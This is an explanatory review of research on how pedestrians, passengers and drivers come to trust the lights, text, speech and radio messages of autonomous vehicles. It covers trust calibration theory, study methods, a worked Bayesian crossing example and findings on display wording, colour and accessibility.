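# Human trust in the messages autonomous vehicles send to people and to each other

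## Who a driverless car sends messages to, and what it means to trust them

Driverless cars send messages to their passengers and to the people and vehicles around them. For example, as a car nears a crossing where a woman is waiting, a band of light on its front pulses to show her that it is going to stop. A synthetic voice tells a passenger in the back seat that the car is slowing for a pedestrian. The car also sends a radio signal to the car behind, whose cameras do not yet have the crossing in view. These messages help only if the people or software receiving them accept them as true.

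### Messages and motion

The pulsing light is an external display, which engineers usually call an eHMI (external human-machine interface). The term covers any lights, screens or sounds on the outside of a car that are meant for people nearby. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on such displays. Pedestrians feature in 424 of them, drivers of other cars in 73 and cyclists in 51, so most of the evidence on trust in these displays is about people on foot. Lights and screens are by far the most common designs, though engineers have also tried animated eyes, synthetic sounds and zebra crossings that the car projects onto the road.

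An in-vehicle explanation is a spoken, written or drawn statement to the passenger of what the car is doing, why, or both. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, points out that it can also cover what the car perceives. For example, a screen could show a pedestrian the car's sensors have detected.

The signal to the car behind is a vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) message, meaning data or text that one vehicle sends another by radio. People usually cannot understand these messages, according to *CoopReflect* (2025), a paper on training driving software to communicate in ordinary language. When the message is raw data, human trust is hardly involved, because software in the following car decides what to do. But if the message is in plain language, a person in that car could read and judge it too. In an example from *SafeCoop* (2025), a car announces that it will slow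 down because a cyclist is merging from the left.

All of these are explicit messages, signals whose only purpose is to tell someone something. The woman at the crossing can also see how fast the car is going, how far away it is and whether it is braking. Researchers often call these motion cues implicit communication. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) class a vehicle's speed and braking in ordinary traffic as implicit, and its driver's eye contact and hand gestures as explicit. A driverless car still provides the motion cues, but it has no driver to make eye contact or gesture.

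Pedestrians still rely mainly on a car's motion, as Tran and colleagues report, but that motion is ambiguous when the car begins to slow. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) explain in *eHMI for All* that the car may be giving way, approaching with caution, or uncertain about what is ahead. External displays are mostly meant to resolve this ambiguity. Pedestrians see the display on a moving car, just as passengers hear the car's voice while feeling it brake, so any experiment on messages has to work out whether people were responding to the message or the motion.

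### What the person in the car still has to do

Much of the research on explanations concerns automated cars that still need a person. The usual scale of automation comes from SAE, a professional body of engineers, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, describes what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level.

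At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the person is still the driver and must supervise constantly, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the person can stop driving until the car requests a takeover, and then they must drive. At Level 4 the car does not ask the person to take over within the area and conditions it can handle. The handout's example is a local driverless taxi, which may not have a steering wheel. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes Level 4 as "system drives, you ride" in *Levels of Automation*.

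The same dashboard message therefore has different uses in different cars. A Level 2 driver who sees "Slowing for roadworks" can check whether the car is slowing and brake if it isn't. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film might take the message as a hint that a takeover request is coming. The taxi passenger has no driving to do, so the message can only make them feel better or worse about the ride. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, separates these roles for the same reason, and adds that people outside the car often have no established relationship with it. The woman at the crossing, for example, did not buy the car, book it or read its manual.

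### Trust, reliance and getting them wrong

Several studies in this field take their definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and vulnerable. This fits a pedestrian well, because she wants to cross, does not know whether the car will stop, and may be badly hurt if it doesn't.

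Reliance means acting on the car or its message, for example by stepping into the road. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time or switching it on is too much trouble. Similarly, a pedestrian who trusts the car's light may wait because she is holding a small child's hand, and one who is late may cross even though he doubts the light.

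One objection to this use of "trust" is that people can only rely on a car, not trust it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, note that people can feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but not when an object they merely relied on breaks. They reply that people often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, and so go from relying on them to trusting them. Lee and See's definition does not require betrayal, which makes trust easier to measure.

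Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust beyond the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The corresponding behaviours are misuse, where people rely on automation when they should not, and disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mill operators' rejection of automated controllers.

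Pedestrians can fail in both of these ways too. Kaleefathullah and colleagues define misuse of an external display as walking onto the road without critically evaluating what the display indicates. Disuse would be refusing to cross in front of a car that reliably gives way.

Lee and See also describe resolution, a property that gets less attention than calibration. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent car and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution, even if their trust is right on average.

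### Trust in the car and trust in its message

A person can believe the message and doubt the car, or the reverse. One pedestrian may accept that the light accurately shows what the software intends, but still wonder whether the car can stop on a wet road. Another may be sure that driverless cars stop for people, but not trust their lights or not know what the lights mean. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between parts of a machine.

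Researchers can separate the two on purpose, as Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) did in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, a virtual reality study with 18 participants, some of whom met cars with erroneous displays. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues, 2022) applies the terms "distrust" and "overtrust" to the display alone. Distrust in the display makes pedestrians less willing to use its information. Overtrust leads them to rely on the signal and pay too little attention to how the car is moving.

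The same split exists inside the car, where Feng treats the car's advice, conversation and driving as separate targets of trust. Feng warns that plausible wording can change a person's confidence without changing the car's competence. Good route suggestions might make someone more willing to let the car handle a difficult junction, though Feng leaves open whether this happens.

Questionnaires often blur the distinction between trusting a car's messages and trusting the car itself. Kaleefathullah and colleagues asked people whether they trusted "the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle", which covers both the braking and the light. Colley and colleagues used, among others, the statement "I trust the system." If the score drops after a misleading light, we can't tell from the answer alone whether people have lost trust in the light, the car or both.

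### How studies measure trust

*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) sorts the measures in street-crossing experiments into what people do (whether and when they cross), what they feel (trust, confidence, safety) and whether they interpret the display correctly. Interpretation is worth measuring separately, because a pedestrian can understand what a light means and still not believe it.

Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Colley and colleagues asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with two statements about trusting and relying on the system. In their 2020 experiment, Kaleefathullah and colleagues collected a spoken rating from 1 to 10 after each of 50 crossings, which let them track how trust rose and fell.

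The standard measure of reliance outside the car is when a person steps into the road. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers timed this in seconds from the start of each trial in which the car gave way. When the car did not give way, they recorded where the person was standing as it passed, which shows who would have been in its path.

People's trust ratings and their behaviour can differ. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, people reported more trust when the cars had a light band. With the light, those playing a driver entered the junction sooner and those playing a cyclist entered it later, but the light made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped out. Someone might also step out early because they trust the light, judge braking well, or are impatient, so an early step doesn't by itself show trust.

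Inside the car, the behavioural measure of trust is whether the driver takes back control. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, followed drivers' trust through error-free driving, takeover requests and malfunctions. Even here, one action can have several meanings. Feng imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready," which might express confidence in the car, a wish to cooperate, or actual readiness to drive. In a driverless taxi there may be no control to take back, which leaves researchers with ratings and with choices such as whether the person would ride again.

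### Where the studies take place

The cheapest method is to show people a video, often over the internet. Hensch and colleagues (2022) filmed a real BMW driving through a car park at 15 km/h, added a light to its windscreen with editing software, and showed the result on a monitor to 36 people, about half of them aged 65 or over. Such studies are easy to run and can reach people who would never visit a laboratory, but the people watching are not about to walk in front of a real car.

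A virtual reality headset lets participants walk. Colley and colleagues gave pedestrians a space of about seven metres by two, put cyclists on a stationary bicycle with a fan blowing at them, and sat drivers at a gaming wheel. A projection-room simulator, which researchers call a CAVE, shows the street on the walls around the participant, who wears only tracking glasses. The University of Leeds CAVE, which Kaleefathullah and colleagues used in 2020, measures nine metres by four, large enough for participants to cross a single-lane road in front of a virtual car approaching at 48 km/h. Researchers use driving simulators to study people inside the car, and can stage malfunctions in them that would be unacceptable on a public road.

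The last option is a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person hidden by a costume or some other disguise drives a real car so that it appears to drive itself. This is about as realistic as a test can be without an automated car, but it costs more and gives researchers less control over what happens.

A study's setting may well affect its results. Tran and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that virtual reality studies tend to clearly favour external displays, while tests with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give more mixed and sometimes inconclusive results. Simulator participants also tend to be young, with none over 35 in the Leeds study and none over 30 in Colley and colleagues' study. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers, up to late 2022, on calibrating trust in automation of all kinds, and counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies.

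### Higher trust or more accurate trust

In Colley and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 2.97 out of 5 without the light band and 3.72 with it. In their virtual street, the light came on when a car was going to give way, so participants were never wrong to believe it. A truthful light raised trust, but the experiment did not test whether the same people would have noticed a false one.

Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a study that only compares trust with and without an explanation cannot establish whether the extra trust was deserved, because that depends on how good the system is. They left such studies out of their survey. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the usual way to find out is to vary how trustworthy the system is and measure whether people's reliance changes accordingly.

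Matching trust to a system's average reliability is not enough either. Suppose a light that signals a car will stop is right on 95 of every 100 approaches. A pedestrian who follows it 95 times out of 100, picked at random, trusts it the right amount on average, but she will still step out in front of nearly all of the five cars that do not stop. She needs to recognise which five they are, probably by watching whether the car is braking. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on AI explanations for non-experts, also emphasises recognising when a system is reliable and adapting to it, whereas much research still records trust as one overall score.

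The highest possible trust score is therefore a poor target. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people about facial recognition and biometric payments, treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The warning is sensible, but no single score is right for every system, since complete trust in a very good car may be more accurate than moderate trust in a bad one.

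The question for all the research on these messages is whether an understandable message makes trust more accurate or merely raises it. Designers often hope to make trust more accurate through transparency, which is how far a system lets people see what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how sure it is. But in work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), cited by Wischnewski and colleagues, people who could see more of how a system reached its answers were worse at catching its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

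## How a message should change trust, according to theory

A message can make trust more accurate only if it gives people information about the car that they did not already have. Lee and See's 2004 review describes what that information can be and how people use it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. The woman at the crossing learns about performance when she watches the car stop for other people. A passenger who hears that the car has detected a pedestrian learns something about process. People would learn about purpose by reading a notice on a taxi's door that the taxi gives way at crossings.

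People also infer one kind of information from another. A pedestrian who sees a car stop for a cyclist may conclude that its sensors can detect people, and so expect it to stop for her too. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when people then see something that contradicts such an inference, for example when a car signals that it will give way and drives on. They also expect trust to be more fragile when it rests on only one kind of information.

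At first a pedestrian may have no record of a driverless car's performance, only a belief that such cars are meant to stop for people. That belief can be enough for trust. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, which Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of what an automatic system was for started with high trust in its purpose.

Besides calibration and resolution, Lee and See judge trust by its specificity, both over time and across parts of the machine. A pedestrian's trust has high temporal specificity if it falls when fog comes down and recovers when the fog lifts. Operators in experiments from the 1990s showed specificity across parts when they saw one automatic controller fail but kept their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

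Trust also takes time to adjust to events. Lee and Moray modelled this in 1994 with operators who could hand a pump over to automatic control. A fault affected trust most at first, then had a smaller effect that decayed exponentially. Their equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation.

Low trust can sustain itself, because people who avoid a machine don't find out when it improves. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation without relying on it if it only provides information. This gives external displays an advantage, because a pedestrian can stand on the kerb and watch whether cars with lit displays stop.

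### What people bring to the crossing

Two people can see the same light and end up with different levels of trust. *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 studies published between 2002 and mid-2013 and sorts the variation into dispositional, situational and learned trust.

Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al., who applied the three layers to autonomous vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time, so the same person may have a different level of trust on a quiet afternoon than when tired on a dark, wet evening.

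Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. Following Hoff and Bashir, Kraus et al. divide it into initial learned trust, which forms before first use from sources such as advertising, and dynamic learned trust, which builds up during use. A pedestrian meeting her first driverless car has only initial learned trust, and a single crossing gives her very little dynamic learned trust.

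People with a trusting disposition do not necessarily overtrust. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

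### What a message can reveal

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out three levels of information that a machine could give people. It was written for the US Army Research Laboratory and is mainly about robots and planning software, which it calls agents. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen next, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

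For a passenger in the back seat, a level 1 message might be "Slowing down", a level 2 message "Pedestrian at the crossing", and a level 3 message "Stopping before the line, but the road may be icy". The levels are adapted from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and project what will happen.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. Pedestrians are usually short of time. A light that means "I am stopping" shows them the car's intended action, but not how likely the car is to carry it out.

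More information can also take longer to use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, describes an experiment by Stowers and colleagues with software that planned missions for unmanned vehicles. Operators made the best decisions when the software showed them the most information, including its uncertainty, but they also took longer to respond. That delay would matter more to a pedestrian waiting to cross a road than to an operator at a desk.

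According to the update, showing uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable machine. If a car's warnings reliably identify the situations it handles badly, people may come to trust the warnings and feel more comfortable with the car when it gives none.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Lee and See accept that calculating probabilities and losses can show how much trust is justified, but they doubt that people form trust this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of the driverless cars approaching the woman's crossing yield to her. The cars' lights come on in 95% of the approaches where the car yields and, by mistake, in 1% of those where it doesn't.

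In 1,000 approaches, 600 cars yield, 570 of them with their lights on. Of the 400 cars that do not yield, 4 have their lights on. She therefore sees 574 cars with their lights on, and 570 of them, or 99.3%, yield.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence. Before she sees the light, the odds that the car will yield are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. A lit light is 95 times as likely on a car that yields as on one that does not (0.95 divided by 0.01), a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives her new odds:

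1.5 × 95 = 142.5 to 1, a probability of 142.5 / 143.5 ≈ 0.993

Whether 0.993 is high enough depends on how much worse it is for her to be hit than to wait. Suppose that being hit is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, and that any car that does not yield will hit her if she steps out. If waiting is a loss of 1, stepping out has an expected loss of 1,000 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the car will yield. She should therefore step out only if p is more than 0.999. At 0.993 the expected loss is about 7, so she should wait.

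She can also look at how the car is moving. Suppose visible braking has a likelihood ratio of 50 and is independent of the light. The odds rise to 7,125 to 1, a probability of about 0.9999, and she can go. Braking without the light would have given her odds of only 75 to 1, a probability of 0.987, so in this example she needs both the light and the braking.

Now suppose that the lights come on by mistake in 10% of the approaches where the car does not yield, instead of 1%. The light's likelihood ratio falls from 95 to 9.5, with these results:

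| What she sees | Probability that the car yields, with 1% false signals | With 10% false signals |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.993 | 0.934 |
| Light on, car visibly braking | 0.9999 | 0.9986 |
| Light off | 0.070 | 0.077 |

With the worse light, she is still just short of 0.999 after seeing the light on and the car braking. She should wait for more evidence, such as the car stopping completely.

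If her trust is calibrated, she will therefore trust a lit light much less but read an unlit one almost exactly as before. The two lights have similar overall accuracy, with the better one matching what the car does in 96.6% of approaches and the worse one in 93%, but the worse one would show her ten times as many false "stopping" signals.

The weakest assumption is probably that the light and the braking are independent, because the same software may control both. A car might start to brake with its light on, then drive on after the software changes its plan. If half of the cars with false lights also brake at first, seeing the car brake can at most double the odds she had from the light alone. With the better light, the odds that the car will stop are then at most 285 to 1, a probability of 0.9965, so she should still wait.

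She also has to learn which kind of light she is dealing with. After seeing 20 lit lights of the worse kind, she has about a one in four chance of never having seen a false one. In that case, her experience would look the same as with the better light, and she would have little reason to trust the worse one less.

### Why a higher trust rating cannot show calibration

Lee and See advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." In the example, the better light makes trust more appropriate without raising its average level. With that light, a perfectly calibrated pedestrian is 99.3% confident that the car will yield on 574 approaches and 7% confident on the other 426. Her average confidence is still 60%, as it was without any lights, because the light helps her tell which cars will yield but doesn't change how many do.

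Her general trust in driverless cars might still rise, and reasonably so, because the lights help her decide when to cross. But no particular score on a five-point trust scale corresponds to a car that yields 60% of the time.

To make scores on their trust questionnaire easier to interpret, Beltrão and colleagues worked out ranges by comparing people's scores with the words they chose to describe their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" upwards. The respondents had only watched a short video about the technology and were judging a hypothetical use of it, so the ranges show what people mean by a score, but not whether the technology deserves that trust.

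Chen and colleagues instead judge trust by an operator's decisions. They call trust calibrated when the operator accepts correct advice, or rejects wrong advice and substitutes something better. They call accepting wrong advice overtrust and rejecting correct advice distrust.

This works better over many decisions than for a single one. With the better light and visible braking, the woman is right to step out, even though about one car in 7,000 will not yield. If she steps out in front of one that doesn't, she is unlucky, but her trust was not too high for the evidence she had. Lee and See similarly argue that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes turn out badly.

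Two experiments in the 2018 update of the transparency model show how little can be learned from a trust rating alone. In the first, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), software suggested plans for unmanned vehicles. When it showed operators all three levels of information, they were best at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones, and they also trusted it more.

In the other, by Wright, Chen and colleagues, participants guided a convoy using RoboLeader, a program that recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third received the reason and how old that information was. When participants had little other information about their surroundings, those given a reason without its age chose routes best and were least complacent. The other two groups did worse but reported more trust. The researchers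 suspected that people found the age of the information hard to interpret.

Trust therefore rose along with better decisions in Mercado's experiment and with worse ones in the RoboLeader experiment. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they record which advice was right and what people did with it.

### Three predictions about transparency

Transparency may raise trust by reducing uncertainty. Lee and See expect people to trust automation if they can understand how it works and it seems capable of doing what they need. On this view, trust should rise when people learn something from a true message that they could not already see. A light on the car should help most when the car has just begun to slow, which it might do for several reasons, and add very little once the car has stopped. People should also get better at predicting which cars will yield. If their trust rises but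 their predictions do not improve, reduced uncertainty is a poor explanation for the rise.

Transparency could also lower trust by exposing faults. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to increase with transparency, since a person who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Ideally, trust should fall only in situations the car handles poorly. For example, if a message reports that spray is blocking a camera, trust should fall in heavy rain and recover on a dry road. If trust falls just as far for a car that copes well with spray, the message has made people too wary.

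Kraus et al. reason that warning drivers in advance about possible malfunctions might lower their trust at first but protect it later, because a malfunction would no longer surprise them. In their 2019 simulator study, trust did not dip after a malfunction among drivers who had been warned, which fits the predicted protective effect. A study that measured trust only before or only after the drive could miss one of these effects.

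Finally, a message might work as a sign of competence, whatever its content. Lee and See review several studies in which trust depended on features with no obvious connection to how well a system worked. In a 2001 study, readers found a research article more trustworthy when it came with a formal photograph of its author. In a 1999 study, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A calm voice describing every manoeuvre might make a car seem capable in the same way.

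To test whether an explanation's content affects trust, researchers can compare a true explanation with a message that sounds like one but contains no information, such as "The car is slowing because it needs to reduce its speed." If both raise trust equally, the content is not causing the increase. An explanation that people could recognise as wrong would be a stricter test, because it should lower trust.

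Comparing a car that explains itself with a silent one does not show whether the explanation reduces uncertainty or makes the car seem more competent, because either would raise trust. Researchers also need to test an empty message and vary how well the car performs, so that some messages can reveal real faults.

A message may change trust in the car and trust in its messages at the same time. A passenger who hears that the car cannot see past a parked van may trust its sensors less and its messages more. If the two changes cancel out, an overall trust score will not change. Separate questions about the car and its messages could detect both.

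## Surveys and tests of what people take the messages to mean

A pedestrian who misreads a display may trust it for the wrong reason, or ignore it when it is right. Fridman, Mehler and colleagues (2017), in *To Walk or Not to Walk*, ran an early test of how common misreading might be. They made 30 versions of a photograph of a car approaching a crossing without traffic lights, each with a different animated display. They showed every version to 200 online workers, most in the United States and India, and asked whether it was safe to cross. The workers could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

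The graduate students who designed the displays meant 20 of them to tell people to walk. Only six of the 20 got the intended answer from at least 80% of participants. For eight others, more than half of the participants were unsure or thought they should wait. The two displays that meant "don't walk" did better, but no display got the same answer from everyone.

Results on a real street would probably be worse, because the participants could give each animation their full attention and watch it for as long as they liked. But some apparent misreadings may have been distrust. Someone who understood a "walk" sign but didn't believe it would have answered "no", and the researchers would have counted that as a failure of the display.

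### Text, symbols and lights

Text is usually the easiest kind of display to understand at first sight. In *Survey on eHMI concepts* (2019), Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter collected 28 pictures, videos and patent drawings of displays that companies had proposed, and asked a large online sample how clear they were. People generally found text clearest. They also found a zebra crossing projected onto the road clear, but they found lights unclear, and a considerable proportion mistook displays without text for sensors. The comparison was rough because some companies had published a polished video and others only a line drawing.

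Pedestrians can read text only if they are close enough and know the language. Symbols avoid the language problem, and research on road signs suggests people can make them out from further away, though first-time users can take longer to interpret a symbol than a word. A light bar is easy to fit to a car and needs no translation, but a newcomer can't tell from a pulsing band of light alone that the car is about to stop.

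A survey of pedestrians, *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective* (2022), also concluded that text was clear. Of its participants, 68.5% said they would feel safer with a display that used green, text, a symbol or movement. Most proposed displays use at least one of these, so the figure is little help in choosing between them.

### "Walk" or "stopping"

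A display can advise the pedestrian, with a message such as "walk", or describe what the car is doing, with one such as "stopping". Researchers call advice egocentric, because it takes the pedestrian's point of view, and statements about the car allocentric. In a second, more controlled survey in 2019, Bazilinskyy and colleagues compared "Walk" and "Don't walk" with "Will stop" and "Won't stop", in green, red and white. "Walk" in green made the most people feel safe to cross.

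The same three researchers tested far more wordings in *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario* (2022). They analysed answers from 908 people in 54 countries, more than half of whom were in Venezuela. Each person saw 80 of the 227 messages on the bumper of a car in a photograph and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show whether they would cross.

Advice pushed people towards one end of the slider or the other, while statements about the car left them nearer the middle. People also responded to advice faster. For the English messages, the researchers estimated the typical (median) response time in milliseconds as

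3,911 + 59.3 × (number of characters) − 245 if the message is advice.

This gives about 3.9 seconds for "WALK" and 4.4 seconds for "STOPPING". Both times include moving a slider, so only the half-second difference matters. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second.

People may also trust advice more than information. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite experiments by She and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2021, in which an online sample saw 14 messages. Commands such as "cross" and advice such as "safe to cross" produced more trust and compliance than information such as "braking".

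Even so, Tran and colleagues found a consensus in the review literature in favor of statements about the car, although pedestrians in some experiments preferred instructions. One reason to avoid instructions is that several people may see the same display, and "walk" may be right for one and wrong for another. Another is that the car may lack the information to give such advice. It can correctly signal that it plans to stop without having detected a motorcycle overtaking it. Bazilinskyy and colleagues make a similar point about "CROSS PLEASE", which people found compelling but which could be dangerous if they did not check the road themselves.

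The most persuasive wording is therefore also the one a car is least able to guarantee. By contrast, "CAR SLOWS DOWN" left people near the middle of the slider, which may be the right response, because a car that is slowing down will not necessarily stop.

### Whose green light?

A colour signal can also be read from either the pedestrian's perspective or the car's, and it has no words to show which is meant. At a traffic light, green means that the person looking at it may go. On a car, green could mean that the pedestrian may go, or that the car is going and the pedestrian should wait.

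Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin in which a still green light strip meant that a car was waiting and a fast-moving red strip meant that it was driving. Participants instead thought that green meant the car was moving and red meant it was stopping. In Fridman and colleagues' test, most people found green or red headlamps and light strips ambiguous.

Many designers now use cyan or turquoise, which people with colour-deficient vision can see and which traffic signs do not use. This avoids the wrong meaning, but a pedestrian who has never seen a cyan light on a car has to learn what it stands for.

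Words can be ambiguous in the same way. "STOP" on a bumper might be an order to the pedestrian or a description of what the car is doing. In the 2022 experiment, it was less effective than "DON'T WALK" or "WAIT" at discouraging people from crossing, possibly because some people read it as a description. "WON'T GO" was even less clear, with answers that varied widely and averaged close to the middle of the slider.

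### What the car is, what it is doing and what it will do

Messages about the car can describe its automation status (whether it is driving itself), its current action or its intention. Regulators have concentrated on automation status. Tran and colleagues report, for example, that Singapore requires driverless cars to have distinctive lighting that shows when they are in automated mode. A pedestrian who sees this light knows not to look for a nod from a driver, but she can't tell from it whether the car will stop for her.

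People may also find a vehicle's status hard to read. Fridman and colleagues describe a study in which Lagström and Lundgren taught nine participants the messages of a light bar above the windscreen. In the final test, all nine could identify every message except the one for automated mode.

Confusing what a car is doing with what it intends to do can be dangerous. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) compared the two kinds of message in a laboratory study in Dresden. Participants watched videos of an approaching car, seen from the kerb, indicated when they would start to cross and repeatedly rated their trust. The car's signal meant "I am braking" for some participants and "I intend to yield to you" for others.

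Both signals worked when the car was yielding. But cars also slow down for other reasons. In those cases the braking signal was still accurate, yet participants repeatedly took it to mean, wrongly, that the car would yield. Participants rated the two signals similarly for user experience, so asking which one they liked would not have exposed the problem.

The Dresden researchers also studied what people infer when a signal stays off, which few earlier studies had done. When the car failed to yield, the unlit signal drew participants' attention to the failure, whichever of the two meanings the signal had. This matches the worked example above, in which an unlit light was good evidence that a car would not stop. But pedestrians can only make this inference if they know that the car has a signal and would normally use it. On a street where only some cars have displays, a car showing no signal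 might not have a display.

Participants' trust fell sharply after a car failed to yield. In the next trials they were soon crossing as they had before, but their trust ratings took longer to recover. A researcher who measured only crossing decisions would have overestimated how quickly trust recovered.

### Teaching people what a light means

An unclear light signal is less of a problem if people can learn its meaning quickly. *Directional Light-based External Human-Machine Interface with Onboarding* (2026) reports a virtual-reality test of this with 30 participants. The display was a cyan strip along the bottom of the windscreen. When the car was yielding, part of the strip brightened and moved towards the side where the pedestrian was standing. Half of the participants first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the signal, and the other half got no explanation.

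Participants met the car with the light and without it. In each condition, the car yielded eight times and drove past eight times, and participants rated their trust after every encounter on a seven-point scale. In the trained group, the light raised trust by 1.16 points, starting with the first trial. In the untrained group, it made no significant difference until the third trial, but by the later trials its effect was at least as large as in the trained group. With the light, trained participants signalled that they felt safe to cross 1.35 seconds sooner than without it, and untrained participants 0.48 seconds sooner.

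On the first trial, training widened the gap in trust between the two versions of the car, mostly by lowering trust in the one without the light. Each group's trust in each version can be calculated by adding up the coefficients of the statistical model fitted to the ratings. By this calculation, the trained group trusted the car with the light only about 0.2 points more than the untrained group did, and trusted the car without the light almost a full point less.

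The untrained group changed in a similar way as the trials went on. Their trust in the car with the light rose by about 0.10 points per trial, while their trust in the car without it fell by about 0.14. These figures are rough, with only 15 people in each group, but they suggest that people who learn to expect a signal also learn to be wary when it is missing. That is useful if every driverless car has the signal, but if only some do, people may become too wary of perfectly good cars without it.

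The light in this experiment was always accurate, and the car braked the same way every time it yielded, so participants could have been learning the braking pattern as well as the light. Because the light never gave a false signal, the experiment also could not test whether training would help people notice one or make them less likely to look for one.

### People whom a single channel excludes

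A blind pedestrian can't use a purely visual display, and a deaf pedestrian may not be able to use a purely spoken message. Researchers have mostly studied people who are neither blind nor deaf. Tran and colleagues reviewed 620 publications and classed 11 as focusing on differences in ability, 10 on culture and 30 on age.

In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) worked with deaf and hard-of-hearing people. They began with focus groups of 12 people, six of whom had hearing loss, and the others were mostly researchers and designers. The groups watched videos of six kinds of display. Text got the highest average trust score, 3.50 out of 5, closely followed by a symbol and a light bar. A cyan marker on the windscreen that pointed at the pedestrian scored lowest, at 1.96. The marker resembles the directional light that raised trust in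 the virtual reality study, but people in that study had many encounters to work out what the light meant.

The participants also thought cars should not give pedestrians advice about crossing. One participant, a researcher, said, "The choice has to be down to the pedestrian."

Xu and colleagues tested 32 people in virtual reality, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. Average trust was 3.30 out of 5 with no visual display, 3.78 with a light bar, 4.25 with a light bar and a symbol, and 4.30 with a light bar and text. Adding speech, such as "I'm stopped", raised the average from 3.74 to 4.08. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how the displays affected trust, though most of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants wore hearing aids or implants. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for an average of 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32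 for the hearing participants. They were also about 20 years older on average, so age may explain some of that difference.

Trust went up with the displays, but they had no significant effect on how understandable participants rated the car. This result does not fit well with the idea that displays raise trust only by making the car easier to understand. Perhaps people already understood a car that was visibly slowing down and found the display reassuring.

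The symbol was also less neutral than the researchers intended. They wanted it to avoid giving instructions, but it showed a standing figure while the car was slowing and a walking figure once the car had stopped. Anyone who has used a pedestrian crossing is likely to read the figures as "wait" and "walk".

Xu and colleagues cite a workshop on the needs of blind people and people with low vision, in which Colley and colleagues found that participants preferred speech to other sounds. A later virtual reality study suggested that messages with more content could reduce mental effort. However, in a video survey by Haimerl and colleagues that included people with intellectual disabilities, sound alone did worse than a visual display or a combination of the two. A combination is the usual recommendation, and *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) similarly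 proposes using symbols and text together, so that people who cannot read or do not know the language can rely on the symbols.

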